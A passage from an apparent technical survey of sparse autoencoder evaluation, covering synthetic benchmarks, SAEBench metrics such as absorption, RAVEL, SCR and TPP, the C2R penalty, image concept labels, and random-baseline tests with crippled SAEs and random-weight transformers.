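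Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. It doesn't seem to result from stopping too early, because doubling the training at one setting moved the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. It also doesn't depend on the protocol's unusual optimiser, which uses the whole dataset at every step. Plascencia trained 3,300 more SAEs with ordinary small batches, across all 165 combinations, and again found no recoveries and no merges. A third of those SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.

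The reconstruction is less surprising given the SAEs' L0. In the SAEs with 256 latents, between 29% and 48% fired on an average sample, which is 75 to 123 latents in a space of 64 dimensions. With more active directions than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct an activation without finding anything sparse in it. Some of these latents may have fired only negligibly, since the count includes any value above 0.00000001. Even so, a researcher would reject these SAEs on L0 alone. The experiments of Korznikov and colleagues are a more serious warning about the usual proxies, because their SAEs had the correct L0.

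The absence of merges doesn't necessarily contradict the toy models in which L1 SAEs absorbed parent features. Those SAEs first had to learn directions close to the true ones, which the diffuse SAEs mostly failed to do. Plascencia also counts a latent as a merge only if it is almost exactly a combination of two features. The study doesn't compare SAE designs, and it is still unknown whether TopK or Matryoshka SAEs would escape the diffuse phase on this data.

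### Are synthetic tests a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use their lower-bound test to show that SAEs have the same problems on synthetic data with linear features as on language models. This weakens the common defence that SAEs do badly because language models don't represent concepts as linear features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their rankings resemble those on language models. On SAEBench, too, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly. This agreement is encouraging, but it is only as reliable as the language-model scores, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call noisy.

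The benchmark is a lower bound only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every respect that matters, which is doubtful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random features would overlap less in 6,000 dimensions than their 16,384 do in 768. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate the interference in a large language model, and a design that fails on the benchmark because of interference might do better on the real model. The published BatchTopK SAEs did much better on SynthSAEBench than on Korznikov and colleagues' test. SynthSAEBench has more realistic correlations and hierarchy and is also less crowded, so this result casts doubt on Korznikov and colleagues' similar claim that more realistic data would only make their test harder.

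Real features may also have useful structure that random directions lack. In a language model, related concepts may have similar directions, or a single feature may span several dimensions, as with the circles that represent days and months. An autoencoder designed to use such structure has no advantage on synthetic data without it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, strength of correlation or degree of hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

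Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how much some of these choices matter. Changing the correlations, frequencies or depth of the hierarchy didn't change the overall ranking, with Matryoshka best on latents and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction. The ranking did change when they varied how much a feature's strength fluctuates. L1 SAEs went from the lowest MCC of all the designs at the standard setting to the highest when strengths fluctuated widely, and the researchers don't know why they did so well there. A ranking by MCC can thus depend on a property of the data that no one has measured in a language model.

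A good synthetic score is even weaker evidence, because researchers can tune a design to the benchmark. Chanin suspects that Claude's improvements are partly tuned to this one synthetic model, and plans to test them on a set of models with different properties. On language models, the encoder with the second look seemed to break at the correction strength that had worked best on SynthSAEBench. At lower strengths, Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise in SAEBench, and estimated that properly testing a single change could cost over $1,000 in computing.

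## Labelled-concept benchmarks on language models

Researchers can test an SAE on a language model by labelling texts by topic, language or the author's profession, then checking whether the SAE has latents that match the labels. They use labels because they can't plant features in a model that is already trained. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, does this for more than 200 SAEs.

The SAEs cover seven designs: L1, gated, p-annealed, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, and Matryoshka with the BatchTopK rule. Each design has versions with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with six L0 targets from 20 to 640. They reconstruct the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. All trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences between designs.

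Two of the eight metrics need no labels: loss recovered, measured against zeroing, and an automated interpretability score. For the second, GPT-4o-mini reads a description of a latent and picks out the texts that should activate it from a set of 14, of which four do activate it and ten are chosen at random. Including random texts improves on the procedure in *Jumping Ahead* because an overly broad description now produces false alarms. However, a judge that picks no texts would still be right about ten of the 14, so the useful part of the scale starts near 0.71.

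The other six metrics depend on labels. One is the unlearning test on dangerous biology, which counts only results where the model's accuracy on other subjects stays above 99%.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing asks how well a few latents can classify texts by a label. For a label such as "this review is positive", the procedure is as follows:

1. Run each text through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens.
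2. For each latent, subtract its average on texts without the label from its average on texts with it, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic regression on those k numbers using 4,000 texts, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 others.

SAEBench has 35 such tasks. They cover the profession described in a biography, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code on GitHub, and the topic of news articles. The main results use k = 1, so each classification relies on a single latent.

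For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues ran the same procedure on single entries of the residual stream, which gave an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. Every SAE scored significantly higher, but the SAEs' scores were so close together that the metric is little help in choosing the best design, width or L0. Gao and colleagues had also called their similar test quite noisy.

### The absorption score

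The absorption score uses the first letters of words, because anyone can check them. It works in four steps:

1. For each letter, train a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise tokens that start with it. The probe's direction p stands in for the true feature.
2. Find the latent that best detects the letter. Add further latents as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03, since an SAE may split a letter between several latents without absorbing it. These are the main latents.
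3. On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, work out how much of the letter direction each latent supplies. A latent with activation a and decoder direction d supplies a × (d · p).
4. If the main latents supply less than the activation contains, calculate

absorption = other / (other + main)

Here "main" is the total from the main latents and "other" is the total from all other latents that supply a positive amount. If the main latent for S supplies 1 on the token "short" and a latent for the word "short" supplies 3, the absorption is 0.75. Tokens without a shortfall count as 0, and the final score is the average over all tokens. The absorbed dictionary in the earlier "starts with S" and "short" example would score 0.25, because its parent latent is inactive on a quarter of the inputs that contain the parent feature.

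In the original test, Chanin and colleagues counted a latent as absorbing only if switching it off made the model worse at spelling. This condition works only in early and middle layers, because the model later copies the first letter to another token, and switching off a latent at the original position then no longer affects spelling. SAEBench drops the condition so that the test works at every layer. It also counts partial absorption and absorption shared between several latents, both of which the researchers found when they inspected SAEs by hand.

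Under the published settings, any active latent that overlaps with p even slightly counts as absorbing, so accidental overlaps must add something to the score. An earlier version, which Karvonen and colleagues described in a December 2024 post, required an absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the letter direction.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity inside a model without changing related facts. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations, each with several attributes. SAEBench uses only the cities, with their country, continent and language, and the laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender.

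Suppose the aim is to change the country of Paris to Japan:

1. Run one prompt that mentions Paris and another that mentions Tokyo, and encode the activation at the last token of each name.
2. Copy the activations of a chosen set of latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and put it back into the model.
3. Let the model complete "Paris is in the country of". It should now say Japan.
4. Make the same change and let the model complete "People in Paris speak". It should still say French.

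The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The final score is their average:

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

An algorithm chooses the latents by learning an on-or-off setting for each one from 7,000 examples. It optimizes for high cause and isolation scores together, and SAEBench then tests the choice on 3,000 other examples.

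The useful range of the average score is narrower than 0 to 1. If the SAE's reconstruction does no harm of its own, copying nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, for an average of 0.5. Copying everything gives roughly the reverse and also averages about 0.5. At the top of the range, a supervised method that learns its own directions instead of using an SAE reached 0.87.

### Two tests that switch latents off

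Overwriting a few influential latents can succeed even when a concept is spread over many, so Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that set latents to zero. Zeroing removes a concept only if the chosen latents include everything that represents it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the profession and gender test that Brzozowski and Chung used for aligned training. In one version, the biased classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The program then zeroes the 20 latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe and tests the classifier on biographies that also include female professors and male nurses.

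The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.07/0.35 = 0.2. The unwanted signal is gender in the benchmark's four pairs of professions and sentiment in its four pairs of product categories.

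Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need two labels that go together. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. Then it sets to zero the latents that matter most for one class and measures every probe again:

TPP = average loss of accuracy on the targeted class − average loss of accuracy on the other classes

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.01, the result is 0.19. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores, but the paper treats higher scores as better.)

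In both tests, the program adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after removing the latents, so a large error doesn't disturb the classifier. But any information about gender that the SAE failed to reconstruct also stays in the activation, because removing latents doesn't affect it. A poor reconstruction can therefore still lower these scores, though only indirectly.

The number of latents to remove is a free choice. Twenty is about as many as a person could inspect by hand. The comparison between designs gave similar results for any number from 5 to 50, but not for 500.

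### How the seven designs rank

On the usual plot of loss recovered against L0, the designs differ clearly below an L0 of 100. Karvonen and colleagues rank them, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and L1. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, most of the differences disappear, although the p-annealed and L1 SAEs still perform worse.

The label-based metrics give a different order. The table is for the SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

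| Metric | Best design at L0s of 40 to 200 | Worst design | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK (below 100) | L1 | High |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka, or close to best | No clear loser | Moderate |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | L1 | High |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | L1 | Above 400 |
| SCR | Matryoshka | L1 | Moderate |
| TPP | Matryoshka | L1 | Above 400 |

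Ranking by reconstruction would thus put Matryoshka fifth out of seven, although it leads on most of the tests that use labelled concepts. It beats the other designs by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues say in the paper that it also leads on sparse probing, but in the post that accompanied the final release they call it only "near best" on that metric.

The ranking of gated and p-annealed SAEs also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs have higher loss recovered, but p-annealed SAEs consistently have less absorption. Similarly, in the chess tests, gated SAEs had higher loss recovered but did not detect pieces any better.

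Reconstruction is still useful for identifying the weakest design. L1 SAEs come last on the frontier and also on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. However, the frontier doesn't show which design is strongest, and Karvonen and colleagues say they often can't distinguish the designs in between with their metrics.

The benchmark's rankings can depend heavily on how the SAEs were trained. The December 2024 version reported that L1 SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training recipe for L1 SAEs, and the retrained SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier SAEs had scored well because many of their latents were dead. This makes sense, because a dead latent for the word "short" can't take over from the latent for S. Anyone who read the absorption score without checking for dead latents would have drawn the wrong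 conclusion about the design.

### Effects of L0, width and model

No single L0 is best for every metric. A low L0 often helps automated interpretability, while a high L0 improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP and reduces absorption. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They were surprised that TPP and RAVEL scores kept improving beyond an L0 of 400, well above the usual range. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, which fits the toy models in which too low an L0 produced mixed latents. This doesn't explain why SCR scores don't show the same trend, since SCR tests nearly the same thing as TPP.

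The ranking of the designs also changes with L0. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka is often no longer the best. L1 SAEs have the worst frontier, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 get the highest scores in the whole collection on sparse probing with one latent. They therefore contain the best single detectors of labelled concepts, though they have far more active latents than usual.

For every design, widening the dictionary improves loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsens absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. It lowers SCR scores for most designs but generally raises Matryoshka's. The paper says that Matryoshka is the only design to improve on such tests, but the caption to one of its plots says that L1 SAEs also improve on SCR, from a very low starting point.

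Most of the designs without nesting had lower SCR scores at the larger width, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500. The drop is therefore probably not just due to 20 latents being a smaller share of a wider dictionary. They suspect that scores fall because wider dictionaries split concepts into narrower latents. Too little training could also explain the drop, since every SAE saw the same number of tokens regardless of width. It probably doesn't explain the rise in absorption, because Karvonen and colleagues found in the December 2024 version that absorption increases with training.

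The same trends with width appear in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 models. As the SAEs widen from 16,000 to a million latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability improve, while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse. Sparse probing works better at later layers, but unlearning scores are close to zero at the last layer tested in both the 2B and the 9B model.

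On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results resemble those on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka has no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this, like the other differences on Pythia, to weaker concepts in the small model, and they base their conclusions on Gemma. They may well be right, but the result would be the same if nested dictionaries didn't help on small models, and a test that depends on the model having the concept can't distinguish the two explanations. The evidence for Matryoshka in SAEBench therefore comes mainly from one layer of one model, at one width.

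### C2R, a penalty aimed at absorption

Later researchers have used SAEBench to judge new designs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, wanted to reduce absorption without the loss of reconstruction that comes with nesting. Their method adds a penalty to an existing SAE, usually a BatchTopK one. For each latent i, training finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and charges

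ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or 0 if the cosine is negative. Zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations on every input in the batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The sum runs over a batch because an L1 penalty favours absorption in the earlier example, while the batch norms favour the faithful dictionary. Suppose that, of 100 inputs, 15 have the parent feature alone and 5 have both features. The sum of the batch norms is then √20 + √5, or about 6.7, in the faithful dictionary, and √15 + √10, or about 7.0, in the absorbed one.

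Jin and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee against absorption but concede that it holds only under a condition, which matters more than they suggest. In this example, the sum of the norms is lowest when the parent latent has lost about 37% of its activation on the shared inputs, so the sum by itself would push a faithful dictionary towards *partial* absorption. For the median pair of latents they measured in Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives a loss of about 10%. The factor ρ² counters this push. It is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular, as they are in the faithful dictionary, so the whole penalty vanishes there.

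The norms may not be needed, because an earlier design called OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions without them. The table compares both with older designs, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Lower is better for absorption, and higher is better for the rest. Zeroing the layer changes the model's output probabilities, and the KL score measures how much of that change the reconstruction avoids.

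| Design | Absorption | SCR | TPP | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.268 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.960 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. The SCR and TPP scores have no margins.

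C2R cuts absorption to about a third of the BatchTopK level without worsening reconstruction. But OrtSAE achieves most of the same reduction, and their intervals overlap. They differ more clearly on TPP, where C2R scores almost four times as high, although both scores are tiny. Even Matryoshka's higher score of 0.037 means that removing a class's latents lowered the accuracy of that class's probe by only 3.7 percentage points more than it lowered the accuracy of the other probes.

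Jin and colleagues say at one point that C2R consistently has the best absorption score, but elsewhere they limit the claim to designs that keep full reconstruction. Their results contradict the broader claim, since Matryoshka has less absorption both in this table and on Llama-3-8B (0.035 against 0.041). At layer 12, Matryoshka is only slightly worse than BatchTopK at preserving output probabilities, leaving 4.0% of the change uncorrected compared with 3.8%. At layer 20, in a single run, Matryoshka and C2R shared the highest KL score.

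These results repeat the main finding of SAEBench with SAEs that another team trained on different text. Matryoshka again has the worst reconstruction of the group and the best scores on labelled concepts. The two teams share training and evaluation code, so the replication isn't fully independent.

Two simplified versions of C2R also show how a single score can be misleading. Removing the factor ρ² lowered the KL score to 0.844, far below that of any other SAE in the study, but raised the automated interpretability score to 0.987, the highest in the study. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the most similar ones reduced absorption to 0.026, better than the finished method, but made decoder directions much more alike, with an average highest cosine of 0.57 compared with 0.33 for BatchTopK.

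The absorption score also varies greatly between models. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 20 with an L0 of 100, it was 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, so a new design has hardly any measured absorption left to remove on Qwen.

### Concept labels on images

Images have one advantage over text for this kind of test, because many come with detailed labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on the outputs of the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They used a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as "striped belly", and a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

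For each label, they find the latents whose firing matches it with the highest F1. They allow either one latent or a group of up to three, where the group counts as firing if any member does. An algorithm builds the group by repeatedly adding the latent that best covers the labelled images not yet covered. Groups matched the labels better than single latents in every design, which suggests that an SAE often spreads one human concept over several latents.

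Wider dictionaries have an advantage in this kind of matching, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. The chess coverage score has no such correction.

Another test checks whether a matched latent responds to the concept itself. An image generator edits a photograph to change one thing, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella. Latents matched to an added attribute should switch on, and those matched to a removed one should switch off. Checks by a classifier and by people left 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Roughly 10% of the bird pairs that nobody reviewed by hand may still be faulty.

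The match with labels and the response to edits can disagree. For TopK SAEs on birds with CLIP, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a small width and then fell sharply. Across all SAEs, the two scores rose together on birds. On everyday scenes, they were almost unrelated for groups of latents, and for single latents a better match went with a weaker response to edits. One latent that matched "sports ball" shows how this can happen. The four photographs that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and at least one had no ball in it, so the latent probably responds to tennis.

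No design performed best in every test. With CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs responded less to edits of everyday scenes than the other designs did. With DINOv2 on birds, they kept improving with width while the others levelled off or declined. All the designs scored well below linear probes trained on the labels. These SAEs have at most 4,096 latents, and the wider BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs seem to have overfitted on the bird images, so the results are a poor guide to rankings on language models. They are better evidence about the method, since they show that a latent can match a label well for the wrong reason, which sparse probing does not check for.

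### What the labels leave out

With one latent per task, the 35 sparse-probing tasks examine at most 35 of an SAE's roughly 65,000 latents, or 0.05% of the dictionary, and the quality of the rest doesn't affect the scores. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their label-based metrics test only a fraction of each SAE's latents, and that some of the results are noisy because there are so few concepts.

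The labels can also be wrong or too fine. In the bird study, the latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts. They had apparently learned the colour but not the body part, which counts as an error even though "orange" is a good concept. For "striped breast", some apparent errors were annotators' mistakes.

More seriously, the model may not represent a labelled concept as one direction. In *RAVEL*, a city's country determines its continent, so a model might store the two together. Huang and colleagues point out that no method could then score perfectly on both cause and isolation, and that this failure would reveal something about the model. The supervised method's score of 0.87 gives some idea of what is achievable but isn't a proven limit. The probe directions used to compute the absorption score are also only estimates.

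As in the board-game tests, every design is scored against the same list of labels, but the choice of labels can still favour one design. People tend to label broad categories, such as French, positive or attorney, and a nested dictionary is built to keep latents for broad categories. An SAE that replaced its latent for French with 50 latents for different kinds of French text would do badly at single-latent probing, even if the model uses all 50 distinctions. This fits the earlier results, in which Matryoshka SAEs led at the standard settings of SynthSAEBench, where many features form hierarchies, but not on the flat list of chess facts. The Matryoshka results on Gemma are therefore good evidence that nesting preserves the general concepts people ask about, but much weaker evidence that the other tens of thousands of latents are closer to the model's own features.

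## Random baselines

An SAE with 65,000 latents has 65,000 chances to match a label, so some of its latents may match by luck. Researchers can measure this luck with a null test, in which they run the usual benchmarks on an SAE that had little or no chance to learn the model's features. If a high benchmark score is evidence of learned features, this SAE should score much lower than a normal one. Adebayo and colleagues earlier used the same logic on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier.

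If a baseline SAE whose learning is restricted scores as high as a normally trained one, a high score isn't proof that an SAE has learned features. The normal SAE may still have learned some, since two SAEs can reach the same score in different ways. The result also depends on how thoroughly the baseline prevents learning.

### Three crippled SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic data defeated every design except TopK, also built three baselines for real language models:

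- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder trains.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that latents compare with the activation stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a capped decoder (they call it "soft-frozen"), each decoder direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

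These baselines and normal SAEs were trained on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens and had 73,728 latents on Gemma or 131,072 on Llama. The main designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and L1. L0 ranged from 80 to 320.

The paper's summary compares a baseline with a trained SAE on four scores: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test). However, these baseline scores come from different SAEs. The probing score belongs to a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder. The other three belong to capped decoders, in a JumpReLU SAE for explained variance and in BatchTopK SAEs for interpretability and editing. (The body of the paper gives 0.88 for interpretability.)

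The table follows each BatchTopK baseline across the tests, for layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160.

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Capped decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

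No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The capped decoder matches it on editing but has almost twice its error rate on probing with five latents (28% against 15%). The frozen decoder does best of the three baselines on probing but badly on editing. Copying no latents would score about 0.5 on editing, and the frozen decoder's improvement over that score is only a quarter of the trained SAE's.

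Single-latent probing also has a high baseline. In SAEBench, single entries of Gemma's residual stream scored 0.65 without an SAE. The SAEs with a capped decoder or a frozen encoder scored close to that, so their scores are weak evidence that they find concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' leads were larger than chance would explain, using three training runs for each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Six of the ten editing comparisons without a significant lead were against the capped decoder, which no trained SAE significantly beat. Against the frozen decoders and encoders, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 24 editing comparisons. The other four all involved JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19, where the trained SAE scored only 0.511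 and so had almost no lead.

The gap between trained SAEs and baselines varies by SAE design, but not consistently. On single-latent probing at layer 12, the best baseline was 0.2% behind the trained SAE for JumpReLU and 4.0% behind for BatchTopK. At layer 19, the gap was larger for JumpReLU (9.5%) than for BatchTopK (6.0%). For explained variance, the gap was 7% to 8% for both designs at layer 12 of Gemma and 12% to 13% on Llama. Each figure uses the best of five baselines, which favours the baselines when scores are noisy. Weakened versions of TopK also stayed competitive at layer 12.

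The L1 result is a bigger problem for the standard scores. Capped versions of the newer designs explained as much variance as a fully trained L1 SAE, so changing the activation rule made up for the explained variance lost to the cap.

### How much a capped decoder can learn

The capped decoder produced three of the four headline scores, and it is the baseline with the most freedom to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Suppose a decoder direction starts at r, perpendicular to a feature f, with both of length 1. Training can turn it to

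d = 0.8r + 0.6f

The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, so the rotation can make the cosine with the feature nearly 30 times as large.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the allowed distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the capped SAE must work through "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation shows that the latents can't match a feature exactly. But 37 degrees is not a small adjustment, and several latents could turn towards the same feature, and their random parts would then partly cancel when they fire together.

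They also tried tighter caps. Together with the results for frozen and fully trained decoders, those results show how the scores change as the limits on the decoder loosen. All the SAEs in this table are BatchTopK, with starting directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Largest turn allowed | Cosine it can reach with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
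| None | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues call the probing and editing scores largely stable, but they compare only the capped SAEs with the trained one. The results for a fully frozen decoder show that the editing score is less stable than this comparison suggests. Turning the decoder directions by just 18 degrees moves the editing score three quarters of the way from the frozen decoder's score to the trained SAE's. The editing score therefore depends on learned directions, though they don't have to be very accurate.

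Single-latent probing shows no such rise. This makes sense because probing uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder trains freely in all of these SAEs. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor null test for probing, and for automated interpretability, which also depends most directly on the encoder.

The frozen decoder in the headline results also used random directions that followed the covariance of Gemma's activations, so more of them pointed where the activations vary most. This raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 without training the decoder.

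### Why random patterns pick out concepts

The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for interpretability because its latents respond to random patterns. In this version of the automated interpretability test, half of the texts activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random patterns, though the trained SAE did much better, with an average of 0.90.

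The structure of Gemma's activations may explain this. At an L0 of 160, a latent fires on only about 0.2% of tokens, so a random pattern with a threshold this high selects the few activations closest to it. Gemma produces similar activations for related words in similar contexts, so the selected texts often have something in common. The best latents that Korznikov and colleagues found in the crippled SAEs included some for future deadlines and some for measurements.

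These latents respond to real patterns in Gemma's activations. A description of such a latent can be accurate even though the SAE never learned the pattern and Gemma may not use it as a unit.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues based the cap on how one JumpReLU SAE behaved in normal training. It reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.82 after 10%, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. They suggest that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which many small adjustments greatly reduce the loss without giving any latent a new meaning.

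The evidence covers only the first tenth of training. By then, the cosines were already concentrated near 0.8, so the directions had turned considerably. The SAE's explained variance later rose from 0.80 at the first measurement to 0.86, but the paper doesn't report how far the directions had moved by the end of training. It also doesn't claim to have confirmed a mechanism.

Repeated training runs provide evidence against the lazy training hypothesis. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. This would be very unlikely under lazy training. If two latents each have a cosine of c with the same feature and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is c². A value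 of 0.7 therefore requires c to be about 0.84, which means that a latent that started perpendicular to the feature must have turned about 57 degrees towards it.

So most of the latents in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues must have moved much further from their random starts than the cap allows. Delisle and Tan found that the *most influential* latents of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 rarely recur, but they studied a different model and SAE design.

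### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained their SAEs normally and randomised the language model instead. This tests whether a score depends on anything the model has learned. An earlier version had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

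The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and mostly TopK SAEs with a k of 32. The random models included Pythia before any training, a version with all its weights redrawn at random, and a version that kept only the trained token embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens). The control was the trained model given a new random vector at every position, so even two occurrences of the same token had unrelated input vectors.

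In the automated interpretability test, a Llama model used a latent's description to judge whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest, the random models scored relatively low. Explained variance was also much closer between trained and random models than between either and the control. Loss recovered is meaningless here, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE.

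The random models' latents were interpretable mostly because they were simple. In a random network, each token has a fixed embedding, and later layers retain traces of it. Each position holds only one of roughly 50,000 possible tokens, so token identity is a very sparse property. The SAEs on the largest model had about 262,000 latents, enough for several per token.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

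H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and tended to stay lower in random models. High entropy doesn't by itself make a latent interpretable, since the control had high entropy and no interpretable latents. Only the trained models had latents that both fired on many different tokens and matched their descriptions.

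One latent from a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description mentions people or entities with authority over something. A latent like this makes the model look more sophisticated than it is, since a lookup table of tokens would produce the same activations.

Random networks can preserve sparse structure in their inputs. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code in new directions. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. In small experiments, random networks with a ReLU seemed to make some inputs, even noise, easier to encode sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

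The replies to this work were mostly informal. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which summarizes Twitter posts second-hand, says that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but partly due to the automatic description procedure. The reported explanation fits the entropy results, because a procedure that rewards easily described latents will reward single-token latents.

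SAEs on the random-weight chess model, by contrast, recovered almost none of the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is sparse in a way that matches meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. A simpler explanation is that a single word often reveals a text's topic or language, while a model has to compute the board position from the whole game. A random model can therefore pass a test whose answers are visible in individual tokens, so a good null test needs labels that require computation.

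### Checks that crippled SAEs fail

Some scores do separate trained from random SAEs. On labelled images, Klotz and colleagues found that the match between latents and labels dropped clearly for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but an existing score for how consistently a latent responds to one kind of image hardly changed. Their untrained SAE is a harsher baseline than an SAE with a frozen decoder because neither its encoder nor its decoder was trained. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also includes controls with random weights and with shuffled decoder directions.

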